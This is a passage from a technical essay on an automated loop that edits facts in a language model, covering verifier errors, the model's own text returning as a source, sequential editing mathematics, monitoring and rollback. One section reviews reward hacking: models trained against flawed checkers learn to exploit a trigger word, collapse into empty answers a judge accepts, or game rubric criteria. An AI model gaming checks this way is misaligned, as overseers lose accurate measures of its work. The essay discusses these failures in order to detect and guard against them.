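Some evidence also supports self-checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (February 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained three small models only to judge whether their own mathematics answers were right. The smallest model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions rose from 45.6% to 62.3%, and the largest model's rose from 64.5% to 69.5%. The largest also solved nearly as many problems as a copy trained to solve them (38.4% against 38.9%), using about a quarter as many tokens. Training the models to solve problems did much less to improve their judgement, and made one of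 them worse at judging.

So developers can train models to check themselves. But the training labels came from comparing each answer with an answer key, and the best of these judges was still wrong about 30% of the time. Mathematics also suits the method because a careful reader can find a mistake in a calculation from the calculation alone, whereas a reader can't tell from the sentence "Dana Whitlock is chief executive of Orrin Marine" that she has retired.

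An operator can detect shared mistakes by giving both judges a hundred wrong answers and counting how many both accept. If each judge accepts 10% of them, both would accept about one if their mistakes were independent, but about eight if the second judge repeated 80% of the first one's mistakes. The wrong answers should be ones that models actually give, because any judge can easily reject absurd ones. The best defence is to use verifiers that rely on different evidence, such as a language model that reads the announcement and a program that looks up the company register. This costs more to build, and the register covers only some kinds of fact.

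### The model's own text comes back as a source

Two checks can also fail together because they rely on the same false page, which the edited model may have generated. Suppose the announcement about Ferrer was a hoax and the loop committed the edit. A user then asks the model for a profile of Orrin and publishes it, and another site copies it. When the loop next checks the fact, it finds two pages that agree with the edit.

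AI search tools often cite machine-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked four such tools 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and a detector classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, reported a share of 42.7% for ChatGPT's sources in June 2026, up from 38.9% in January. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Druck and Smith used a different detector and asked mostly for comparisons of products, places and people.

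Druck and Smith also simulated the cycle. A model answered a question from web pages, expanded one or more of its answers into articles, and received those articles as sources in the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, its ten answers to a question ended up essentially the same. It cited its own articles more often than their share of the sources predicted, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. In one version, adding a single such article made every answer give identical recommendations on 23% of questions, up from 3%. The researchers left out factual questions because those should have only one answer, so the result shows that a model's own text can crowd out other sources, but not that it can turn a true belief into a false one.

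Ordinary accuracy scores may not reveal the problem. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and added up to twenty machine-written pages based on them. Machine-written pages then made up 67% of the collection and about 80% of the search results, but accuracy stayed close to its original 68% because the added pages were correct more often than the originals. In a second experiment, the added pages contained deliberate errors. A keyword search still gave them 19% of the top ten places, but the model rarely cited them and accuracy fell by less than three points. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews earlier findings that neural search systems can rank machine-written passages above human ones with the same meaning.

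The warning sign is that support for an edit keeps growing but none of it traces back to a document from before the commit. Software can check this because the ledger records the commit date. If the model learned the error in training, the check uses the model's release date instead.

The defence is to accept only primary sources, such as a filing by Orrin or an entry in an official register. This leaves many facts unsettled, because obscure subjects often have no good evidence online. It can also delay a correction until somebody files the paperwork. Filtering out machine-written pages is a poor substitute, because a person can copy a model's error and a machine-written page can be accurate.

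### Training the proposer on the gate's verdicts

Finally, developers may use the gate's verdicts to train the proposer, which makes it more likely to produce any kind of edit that passes, including wrong ones. If training continues long enough, the score can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large "gold" model stood in for human judgement, and smaller proxy models learned to imitate its scores. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. When they simply picked the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, the gold score followed the curve

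gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model's answers and the original model's. It measures how far the optimisation has moved the answers. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. The peak is at d = α/(2β). For the best of n answers, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 the curve gives:

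| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.80 |
| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

In this example, the gold score peaks at about 148 answers. Choosing among 22,000 is still much better than not choosing, but slightly worse than choosing among eight. At 24 million, the gain is gone. Reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, followed a similar curve, d(α − β ln d).

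The newer studies that Gupta and Joshi survey use programs and judge models to score answers during reinforcement learning. They show that the type of error matters more than how often it happens. Suppose a checker passes a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones. A right answer then earns 1 − b points on average and a wrong one earns a, so the advantage of being right is

J = 1 − a − b

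If the errors are random, theory predicts that the model still learns in the right direction as long as J is above zero, but more slowly. In one experiment, researchers reversed the checker's verdicts on 40% of the questions, which makes J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct verdicts. But tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were reversed.

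Checker errors are far more harmful when the model can trigger them. In an arithmetic experiment, researchers made the checker accept any answer containing a certain word. The model trained with that checker had 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When a flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. Training can also fail this way without a planted flaw. When researchers trained a model on MATH problems with another model as the judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

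A judge's error rate before training therefore poorly predicts its error rate later. One judge that worked without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Most of this evidence is about mathematics. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and few of the trained models have more than 32 billion parameters.

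Experiments on factual writing show a milder version of the problem. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding a model for the share of its claims that were correct raised that share by 24.7 percentage points. But the new answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's answers, apparently because some of their facts were irrelevant. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all of the gain in correctness. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that one reward that included a term for relevance still increased with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

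A better judge doesn't make up for badly chosen criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to satisfy a list of criteria. Strong judges preferred the trained model to the original when they used the list, but preferred the original when they compared the answers as a whole.

None of these experiments trained a proposer on whether a gate accepted its factual edits. SEAL comes closest because its training used test scores, but that training lasted only two rounds. This is speculation, but a proposer trained for longer might learn to choose facts that are easy to confirm, or to cite the kinds of page that the checker usually accepts.

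A pass rate that keeps rising while accuracy on a separate, hidden audit stalls or falls suggests that edits are passing the checks without being right. The simplest defence is never to train on the gate's results. The proposer can learn from a practice verifier with its own questions and judge, and the gate then tests edits with verifiers that played no part in the training. The operator has to run two sets of checks and give up the most reliable training signal. Adding a trusted checker to the training is a weaker alternative. In the arithmetic experiments, using one every ten steps turned a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required one every second step, and the model still produced the flawed answers. Retraining a judge on the outputs it wrongly accepted also helps, but new searches still find other flawed outputs that it accepts.

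All three routes make some human auditing necessary, because a fault shared by every automated check won't appear in any of their scores. If auditors examine 300 randomly chosen commits and find no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all commits are wrong, provided the auditors are reliable. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours. The auditors need the primary sources, since even specialists did poorly when they checked claims unaided. They also shouldn't see the judge's verdict until they have reached their own.

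## What happens to the model as edits accumulate

The gate tests an edit on the model as it is when the edit is made. After a loop commits another 2,000 corrections, the model has changed, and the edit about Luis Ferrer may no longer work, even though every later edit passed its own tests.

### How sound edits add up to damage

The most direct cause is interference between facts with similar keys. In the earlier example with two weights, an edit to one key moved the output for an overlapping key from 0 to 0.3. If last week's correction is stored under the overlapping key, this week's edit shifts that correction.

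The oldest edits degrade most because more edits come after them. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 8,000 facts into Llama 3 one at a time with RLEdit, an editor in which a trained network produces the weight changes. The model's average score on the original questions and rewordings was 80% across all the edits but 71% for the earliest ones.

Edits also make the weights drift from their original values. The later layers learned in training to use the edited layer's original outputs, so enough drift harms the model even on text unrelated to any edit. In the worst case, the model collapses, which means it loses its general language ability and further edits fail. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that after 1,000 MEMIT edits using facts written as free text, Llama 3.1's score on the multiple-choice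 test MMLU had fallen from 63.3% to 18.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

By 2024, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli had reported in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* that a model loses earlier edits and other skills gradually at first, then abruptly. The abrupt phase is dangerous for a self-correction loop because good results up to one edit are weak evidence that the next hundred will go well.

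Edits can also contradict each other while the model stays fluent. Suppose the loop writes that Ferrer runs Orrin Marine and later adds, in a separate edit, that Orrin's chief executive studied in Lisbon. When Ferrer leaves, the loop replaces his name but keeps the Lisbon edit, which is now out of date. Both edits passed their tests when the loop made them.

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, looked for such contradictions in models edited with AlphaEdit, using between 1 and 10,000 training examples. With more examples, answers to direct questions about the edited facts improved at first, then stopped improving or got worse. Answers to reversed questions ("Which country has Paris as its capital?" instead of "What is the capital of France?") hardly changed. Luo and colleagues interpret this as the old fact surviving beside the new one. When the edited models wrote free answers,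 30% of the failures involved a contradiction between the new fact and a related one, and 35% involved changes to related facts that should have stayed the same, though the categories overlap. Many of the edits were deliberately false, so true corrections may produce fewer contradictions.

### Why the weights keep growing

Liu, Liu and colleagues, who gave the general formula for closed-form editors, also analysed in November 2026 what happens when edits arrive one by one. They compare three ways of adding a new edit with key k and gap r (target output minus current output). K₀ holds the protected keys, K holds the keys of all edits so far including the new one, and Δ is the total weight change before the new edit. With both coefficients in the formula set to 1, the three updates add the following to the weights:

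- Ignoring history: r kᵀ(kkᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹. This is MEMIT run again for each edit.
- Regularising with history: r kᵀ(KKᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹. The keys of earlier edits now count as keys to protect. AlphaEdit works in a similar way.
- Matching the joint solution: (r − Δk) kᵀ(KKᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹. This update also subtracts what earlier edits already do for the new key, and it measures r on the original weights.

The difference is easy to see in a "matrix" with a single weight, which the paper uses to show that its bounds are tight. Suppose there is one protected key, every key equals 1, and every edit has a gap of 1. The table shows the total change to the weight.

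| Edits so far | Ignoring history | Regularising with history | Joint solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |

This is the worst case, because every edit pushes the same weight in the same direction and the gap never shrinks. With 10,000 protected keys instead of one, the changes after 10,000 edits would be only 1.0, 0.69 and 0.5, so the runaway growth occurs in directions that the protected keys barely use.

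For full matrices, Liu, Liu and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much the norm of W (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) can grow in t edits. In these bounds, C_r is the size of the largest gap, C_k is the size of the largest key, λ_min measures the protection in the least protected direction, and α is how much keys vary in the direction where they vary least.

| Update | Upper bound on growth after t edits | Why |
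|---|---|---|
| Ignoring history | t · C_r / (2√λ_min) | Each update has the same maximum size, however many came before |
| Regularising with history | (1 + ln t) · C_r C_k / α | The s-th update is at most C_r C_k / (sα), and 1 + ½ + … + 1/t is at most 1 + ln t |
| Joint solution | C_r C_k / α | The gaps and keys add up in proportion to t, and the inverse shrinks in proportion to 1/t |

Some methods calculate an update and then trim it, for instance by setting its small entries to zero. Trimming makes each update smaller but doesn't change the type of growth. In the paper's tests on a version of AlphaEdit that doesn't account for earlier edits, four such methods delayed failure by only a few hundred edits.

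The first two bounds are weakest when the model is already failing, which is when an operator most needs them. They treat C_r and C_k as constants, but both can grow with the weights when an editor measures keys and gaps on the failing model. The joint solution avoids this feedback because it takes its keys and gaps from the original model.

### Solving all edits together, one at a time

The joint solution sounds as if the editor would have to start again with every new fact, but it can update the previous answer. Write the solution for the first j edits as Δⱼ = BⱼAⱼ⁻¹, where

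Aⱼ = λ₁(k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kⱼkⱼᵀ) + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ

Bⱼ = λ₁(r₁k₁ᵀ + … + rⱼkⱼᵀ)

A new edit with key k and gap r adds λ₁kkᵀ to A and λ₁rkᵀ to B. Since Bⱼ = ΔⱼAⱼ, the new B is

Bⱼ₊₁ = ΔⱼAⱼ + λ₁rkᵀ = Δⱼ(Aⱼ₊₁ − λ₁kkᵀ) + λ₁rkᵀ = ΔⱼAⱼ₊₁ + λ₁(r − Δⱼk)kᵀ

Multiplying by the inverse of Aⱼ₊₁ gives the update:

Δⱼ₊₁ = Δⱼ + λ₁(r − Δⱼk)kᵀAⱼ₊₁⁻¹

In exact arithmetic, this gives the same weights as one calculation over all j + 1 edits.

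The result holds only if the editor keeps a copy of the original weights and takes every key and gap from it. The match is exact for one layer, or for several layers that the editor treats separately. MEMIT normally edits several layers in turn, so a change to one layer alters the inputs to the next and the match is no longer exact. This did little harm in practice. On Qwen3-8B, a version that recalculated each target on the current model wrote 93.8% of 10,000 facts, against 92.1% for MEMIT's own joint calculation.

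Rounding has a larger effect. After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, the joint calculation wrote 91.3% of the facts. The fastest sequential version, which updates both the inverse and the weights at each step, wrote only 81.2% because rounding errors accumulated. A version that stores A and B and recalculates the weights from the original ones each time matched the joint result. The paper's reported time of 9 hours for 10,000 edits, against 16 for MEMIT, is for the fastest version.

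The main test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the false facts in CounterFact. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, writing one fact at a time, both failed after 2,000 of 10,000 edits. They stopped writing new facts reliably, and the model's score on a sentiment test dropped. Joint editing kept working through all 10,000, as did the sequential version that matches it. After the last edit, the AlphaEdit form of that sequential version still gave the new fact for 92.5% of the edited prompts and 71.4% of their rewordings. It gave the original answer to only 20.8% of unrelated prompts, but GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged, scored 21.6%, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from how the test scores answers.

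Some results still get worse even when growth is bounded. On Qwen3-8B, the share of facts written successfully fell from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000. The joint solution is a compromise between all the new facts and all the protected ones, so each additional fact leaves less room for the rest. The norm of the first edited layer also rose, from 170 to 212. The MMLU score fell from 72.5% to 70.5%, but this drop could easily be chance, because all the general scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests tests of only about 200 questions.

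### Running normalisation and choosing layers

Some editors last a long time without solving all edits together. *More Edits, More Stable* traces this to a step that several of them share, called lifelong normalisation. For each new fact, the editor calculates a gradient v, which gives the direction in which a layer's output should move to make the new answer more likely. It keeps a running mean m and standard deviation σ of the gradients from all edits so far, and replaces v with

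(v − m) / σ

It then calculates a weight change from the result, penalizing large changes. Subtracting the mean removes any push the edits share. A shared push made the single weight in the earlier table grow without limit. Dividing by σ keeps a few large gradients from dominating.

Surprisingly, early edits help later ones. The researchers ran a long sequence of edits, then ran only its second half on a fresh copy of the model. The second-half edits worked better when the first half had come before them, probably because the running mean becomes more accurate. With 100 edits per step, the first step sets the mean entirely, while the 200th moves it only 0.5% of the way towards that step's own average.

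StableEdit, the paper's new editor, therefore begins with warm-up edits. It also corrects for correlations between gradient entries, as well as the spread of each entry. After about 17,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, Llama 3 scored 81.2% on the edited questions. After 500,000 edits, it scored 72.4%, compared with 69.0% for UltraEdit, which StableEdit extends. The decline is slow for so many edits, but the claim in the paper's title that more edits bring more stability applies to the editing process, not to every edited fact.

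For Mistral 7B, removing the normalisation apparently made the edits too small to have any effect, which is milder than the collapse the paper describes. The score on edited questions fell from 78.9% to 39.13%, almost exactly the 39.14% the model scored before any editing. A loop should therefore treat unusually small weight changes as a warning too.

The mathematical argument assumes that edits keep coming from the same mix of facts and that the gradients change ever more slowly. A loop that corrects facts about company officers for months and then moves to medical guidelines would break the first assumption. A test that used medical facts for the warm-up and general ones for the main run is somewhat reassuring, because scores changed by less than half a point on average. But the test changed only the facts used at the start of the run, not those in the middle.

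HiEdit limits the damage by changing fewer layers. For each fact, one trained network chooses about half of the available layers to edit, and a second network produces the changes. After 8,000 single edits from ZsRE, Llama 3 scored 82.1% on the edited questions and 75.2% on the earliest edits, compared with 81.4% and 70.7% for RLEdit, which changes all the layers. The choice of layers matters mainly for preserving what the model already knows. When layers were chosen at random, the model scored nearly as well on the new facts (81.0%), but its score on unrelated questions fell from 48.4% to 30.3%.

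Wang, Sun and colleagues also ran 20,000 single edits. With other editors, scores on most general language tests fell sharply after 5,000 edits. With HiEdit, most scores were close to the unedited model's at 10,000 edits, and the paper describes performance at 20,000 as still strong.

The scores on unrelated questions should be read with care in both papers, because editing changed answers that should have stayed the same. Unedited Llama 3 answered about 39% of those questions correctly, while the models edited with either HiEdit or StableEdit answered about 48% correctly. If the edits had preserved everything else, the score would have stayed at 39%. The editing may have taught the model the style of the test.

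### Why reported limits differ

Published figures for how many edits a method can handle contradict each other. The table gives scores on edited ZsRE questions for 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

| Editor | Total edits | Edits per step | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 8,000 | 1 | 16.2% | Wang, Sun and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | 20,000 | 100 | 86.1% | *More Edits, More Stable* |
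| RLEdit | 6,000 | 1 | 0% | Liu, Liu and colleagues |
| RLEdit | 8,000 | 1 | 81.4% | Wang, Sun and colleagues |
| RLEdit | 20,000 | 100 | 91.1% | *More Edits, More Stable* |

Grouping probably explains most of the difference for AlphaEdit. Writing 20,000 facts in groups of 100 takes 200 weight changes, each solving for 100 facts together, while 8,000 single edits take 8,000 changes. Only results for single edits are therefore relevant to a loop that commits corrections one at a time. Grouping can't explain the gap between 0% and 81.4% for RLEdit, since both teams edited one fact at a time. RLEdit depends on a network trained beforehand, so differences in that training are a plausible cause.

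The kind of fact also matters. HSE, another editor that takes history into account, scored 97.8% after 6,000 edits from ZsRE but 64.6% after 6,000 from CounterFact. Free text is harder still. In tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, the similarity between Llama 3.1's answers and the correct text (1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.75 after ten MEMIT edits to 0.20 after a hundred. Their method, which trains a small separate module for each fact and leaves the model's weights unchanged, stayed at 1.00 through 1,000 edits.

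Changing the metric can reverse a ranking. After 8,000 edits on CounterFact, AlphaEdit scored 73.1% and HiEdit 66.5% on the usual metric, which cuts the old and new answers to the same length before comparing them. When Wang, Sun and colleagues instead checked every token of the new answer, AlphaEdit scored 11.6% and HiEdit 31.7%.

Finally, a measured limit on edits can be no more precise than the spacing of the tests. In one experiment, RLEdit wrote 88.0% of CounterFact facts after 300 edits and none after 6,000, the next point in the comparison, so it could have failed anywhere between the two.

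### A monitoring schedule

None of these studies tests a schedule for monitoring a live loop, so the schedule below is only a reasoned starting point. It is for a loop that has already made about 10,000 single edits, and any alarm is a reason to rebuild the model early.

| When | Check | Model answers needed | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every edit | Total weight change in each edited layer | None | Growth over the last 100 edits is more than double, or less than half, that over the previous 100 |
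| Every edit | Ledger entries that mention the old or new answer | None | An entry depends on the old answer |
| Every 100 edits | Replay of 300 randomly chosen earlier edits | 300 | At least 5 have stopped working |
| Every 100 edits | Contradictions among 100 edited facts, with four questions on each | 400 | More contradictions than after the last rebuild |
| Every 500 edits | 2,500 unrelated questions, compared with the original model | 2,500 | Score more than 0.7 points lower |
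| Every 1,000 edits | Rebuild from the original weights, replay of all current edits, and both question sets | 12,900 | The rebuilt model fails the gate |

The replay should include only edits that worked when the loop committed them and whose facts haven't changed since. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 0.5% of good answers as failures. If no edits have been lost, a replay of 300 edits will show about 1.5 apparent failures on average, and five or more only about 2% of the time. If the model has lost 3% of its edits, the replay will show five or more about 98% of the time. After a sudden collapse, the loop would write at most 100 more edits before the next replay.

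Random replays are much worse at finding one particular loss. Each covers 3% of 10,000 edits, so ten replays have a 26% chance of including the Orrin edit. The schedule therefore replays every current edit after a rebuild.

To find contradictions, the loop could test the model on who runs Orrin, which company Ferrer leads, whether Whitlock is still in charge and where Orrin's chief executive studied. Searching the ledger takes less compute and catches some problems sooner. When Ferrer leaves, software can list every entry that names him or relies on his appointment, including the one about Lisbon. The loop should then recheck those facts instead of deleting them automatically, since his departure doesn't change where he studied.

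As at the gate, the comparison with the original model should leave out the edited facts and use fresh questions each time. If 4% of the answers have changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference in accuracy on 2,500 questions is 0.4 points. Raising an alarm at a measured loss of 0.7 points then catches a true loss of 1 point about 77% of the time, and gives a false alarm about 4% of the time when there is no true loss. This check and the replays together give about three false alarms in 10,000 edits, which is acceptable if a rebuild takes little compute.

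Tracking weight change takes almost no computation, but it may give little advance warning. In one of the runs by Liu, Liu and colleagues, the norm rose sharply around 6,000 edits, at about the same time as performance fell. It can also vary widely from one edit to the next, so the loop should average it over many edits. In their stable run on Qwen3-8B, growth in the first edited layer slowed from 7 to 3 units per thousand edits.

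A rebuild starts from the original weights, leaves out edits that newer ones have replaced, and writes the rest together. This removes accumulated rounding errors and most of the effects of edit order. For a closed-form editor, the slow part is finding the keys and gaps, which took about 8 hours for 10,000 facts in the Llama 3 experiments. If the ledger stores the keys and gaps, the loop can skip that step. Storing one edit to one layer of Llama 3 takes 14,336 numbers for the key and 4,096 for the gap, or about 74 kilobytes, so 10,000 edits to five layers take about 3.7 gigabytes. The remaining calculation is short, because inverting the matrices for all five layers takes about 3 seconds.

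Rebuilding takes more compute when the loop trains modules, but training on similar facts together can be worth it. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained shared modules on groups of about 13 similar facts. The output's similarity to the correct text was 1.00 when they trained on each group together and 0.74 when they added the facts one after another.

The rebuilt model is a new candidate, so it has to pass the gate before it replaces the incumbent. The whole monitoring schedule takes about 25,000 answers per 1,000 edits. The invented gate for Orrin takes 420 answers per edit, or 420,000 per 1,000 edits, so monitoring adds about 6% to the number of answers needed for testing.

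## Undoing edits

Suppose an operator learns in June that the announcement of Luis Ferrer's appointment was a hoax. The loop committed the Ferrer edit in March and has made forty more since. An ideal rollback would produce the model the loop would have now if it had never made that edit. Writing "Whitlock" back as a new edit is easier, but it leaves the bad edit in the weights with another on top of it.

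The table compares five better ways to undo edits. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model or of the matrices that the loop edits. The storage figures are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| Design | Exactness | Cost | Effect on later edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a checkpoint | Exact | About 1.2 gigabytes per copy of five edited matrices | Removes all of them |
| Subtract the stored change | Exact only if no later edit took account of it | Almost none | Can weaken them |
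| Switch off a separate module | Exact if each module builds only on the original weights | A search for the right module at every question | Usually none |
| Recompute from the ledger | Exact for one layer if the stored keys and gaps don't depend on other edits | 74 kilobytes per edit and layer, then a few seconds of calculation | Solves them again without the bad edit |
| Reverse without records | Approximate | Hundreds of training steps | Damages some of them |

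### Why subtraction fails

The earlier example of a closed-form edit had a single row of two weights, (0, 0), and an identity matrix that protected both directions. An edit with key (1, 0) and target 1 changed the weights to (0.5, 0). Now add a second edit with key (1, 1) and target 1, and solve for both together:

- Adding kkᵀ for each edit to the identity gives a matrix A with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2).
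- Adding each gap times its key gives B = (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1).
- The weights are BA⁻¹ = (0.6, 0.2), which output 0.6 for the first fact and 0.8 for the second.

If the first edit turns out to be wrong, the operator might subtract its stored change, (0.5, 0). That leaves (0.1, 0.2), which outputs only 0.3 for the second fact. Solving with the second edit alone gives (1/3, 1/3), which outputs 0.67. Subtraction leaves the second fact with less than half that output, although nothing was wrong with the second edit.

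This happens because the two keys overlap. The first edit had already moved the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 0.5, so the second added only (0.1, 0.2) and depends on the first for the rest.

The damage from subtraction depends on how the editor treats earlier edits. The table shows the three update rules from the previous section applied to the same two edits. Every gap is measured on the original weights.

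| Treatment of earlier edits | Weights after both edits | Weights after subtraction | Output for the second fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | (0.83, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.67 |
| Protects their keys | (0.7, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| Solves all edits together | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.3 |

Subtraction is exact only for the editor that ignores history, and that editor's weights can grow with every edit. If it measures gaps on the current model, subtraction is no longer exact even for this editor. The second edit's gap is then 0.5 instead of 1, and subtraction leaves an output of 0.33. LoRA modules that the loop merges one after another have the same problem.

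### Recomputing from the ledger

The sequential method of Liu, Liu and colleagues keeps two sums, A and B, for each edited layer. An edit with key k and gap r adds λ₁kkᵀ to A and λ₁rkᵀ to B, and the loop can recompute the weights at any time as W₀ + BA⁻¹.

Their derivation is for adding edits. The steps below extend it to removing one, and rest on algebra alone, not on any experiment. To remove an edit with key k and gap r, take its terms out of both sums and solve again:

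A′ = A − λ₁kkᵀ

B′ = B − λ₁rkᵀ

W′ = W₀ + B′A′⁻¹

Each edit adds its own term to each sum, and the order of addition doesn't matter, so the result is the joint solution for the remaining edits, as if the loop had never made the bad one.

Comparing the weight changes before and after removal shows what subtraction misses. Write Δ = BA⁻¹ for the total change before removal. Then B = ΔA = Δ(A′ + λ₁kkᵀ), and so

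B′ = ΔA′ − λ₁(r − Δk)kᵀ

Δ′ = Δ − λ₁(r − Δk)kᵀA′⁻¹

In the example, r − Δk is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and kᵀA′⁻¹ is (2/3, −1/3). The correct removal therefore subtracts about (0.27, −0.13) from (0.6, 0.2), which gives (1/3, 1/3). It lowers the first weight by less than 0.5 and raises the second, which makes up for the support the second fact got from the first edit.

A loop should solve from the sums instead of applying this one-step formula repeatedly, which lets rounding errors build up. Recomputing the sums from the ledger without the bad edit is safer still. For one layer of Llama 3, A takes about 0.8 gigabytes and B about 0.2, however many edits they cover. To remove an edit, the loop also needs that edit's own key and gap.

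The main limit is that the stored keys and gaps may depend on earlier edits. Suppose the loop measured the second edit's gap after the first edit and stored 0.5. Removing the first edit then gives (1/6, 1/6), which outputs 0.33 for the second fact, half the correct value. Editors that change several layers in turn have a similar problem. The loop can avoid both problems by taking every key and gap from the original weights and treating the layers separately. Otherwise, it has to find new keys and gaps for every edit made after the bad one, which takes about three seconds per fact at the reported speed.

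### Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the rest

Restoring a checkpoint from before the Ferrer edit removes that edit completely, but also removes the forty good edits made after it. If the loop makes its edits by training, there are no sums to correct, so the loop has to train those forty edits in again.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows that training can be replayed exactly without some of its examples. During the original training, software writes a 32-byte record of the random seed, learning rate and step number for every small batch of examples. A separate list holds the order of the examples. To remove some of them, the software loads the last checkpoint from before any of them appeared and reruns the training from there. It replaces each removed example with a zero-weight dummy, so the others keep their places, seeds and learning rates.

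X tested this on Pythia 2.8B by removing a random 5% of the training examples. All 2.8 billion parameters and the optimizer's internal state matched a separate reference run bit for bit. The replay was also exact for a Llama 3.2 model with about a billion parameters, after X removed 400 of 4,000 examples.

Replay works only if the original run kept the records. It also needs the same software and the same kind of hardware, since small differences in rounding change the result. Finally, training must add up the errors on a batch instead of averaging them, because removing one example from an average changes how much the others count.

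The length of the replay depends on where the removed examples are in the run. If one bad example is equally likely to be anywhere, the replay covers half the run on average. With 400 examples scattered at random, the earliest appears about 1/401 of the way through, so the replay covers more than 99% of the run. The replay may be short if a loop finds one bad edit soon after committing it.

In a self-editing loop, unlike in ordinary training, the edited model may have written the training text for later edits. Some of that text may mention Ferrer, and an exact replay would train the model on it again.

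### Switching off a module

*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes SoLA, an editor designed to support rollback. SoLA trains a LoRA module for each edit and then freezes it. It also stores a key, the model's internal vector at the last token of the edited question. When a new question arrives, the system finds the nearest key. If the distance is below 0.01, it switches on the matching module. Otherwise, the model answers with its original weights alone. An operator can undo an edit by deleting its key.

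Each module adds its output to the frozen original model's output, and no module depends on another. Deleting one key should therefore restore the old answer without affecting the other edits.

The rollback demonstration uses only five questions from ZsRE. Luo, Ran and colleagues deleted the keys for four of them, and the model went back to its original wrong answers. For example, it had learned to date an earthquake to 9 July 1905, and after the deletion it again gave 20 February. The fifth edit, whose key they kept, still worked.

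This demonstration illustrates the mechanism but is too small to show how often it fails. With four successes in four attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. The demonstration also omits the cases most likely to cause trouble, such as rewordings and several edits to the same fact. If a loop has corrected the model's answer about Orrin's chief executive twice, deleting the newer key could make the question match the older one. The model would then return to the first correction instead of its original answer, which is the right result only if the first correction was sound.

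Luo, Ran and colleagues describe SoLA as the first editor with controllable rollback. That claim seems too strong, because deleting an entry from the list in GRACE, a 2023 editor, also undoes an edit.

### Reversing edits without records

An operator may inherit an edited model without its ledger or original weights. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, developed a method for this situation, with malicious edits in mind. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components in order of size:

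M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

A ROME edit adds one component of this kind to the matrix. It has to be strong to change the model's answer, so much of it ends up among the largest components. Youssef and colleagues remove the largest few.

The tests covered 310 ROME edits on each of four models, applied one at a time. For Llama 3, removing the 15 largest components restored the original next token in 80.0% of cases. The model still gave the edited answer in 6.5% of cases and some other answer in the remaining 13.5%. The best results for the other models were 94.5% for GPT2-XL, 80.0% for GPT-J and 62.9% for Qwen2.5. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the best number of components to remove varied between models, and an operator without the original model couldn't tell what it was.

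Youssef and colleagues also trained models to predict the new answer from the edited matrix alone. The models were right at least 88% of the time on the kinds of fact they had been trained on. This could help an operator discover unrecorded edits.

Removing whole components affects every edit in the matrix. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to reverse chosen edits and keep the others. It multiplies each entry of the largest components' vectors by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's answers about the chosen facts resemble those of a copy with all the largest components removed, which serves as a rough reference. A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the end of the subject's name. The operator must know which facts to reverse but doesn't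 need a list of the ones to keep.

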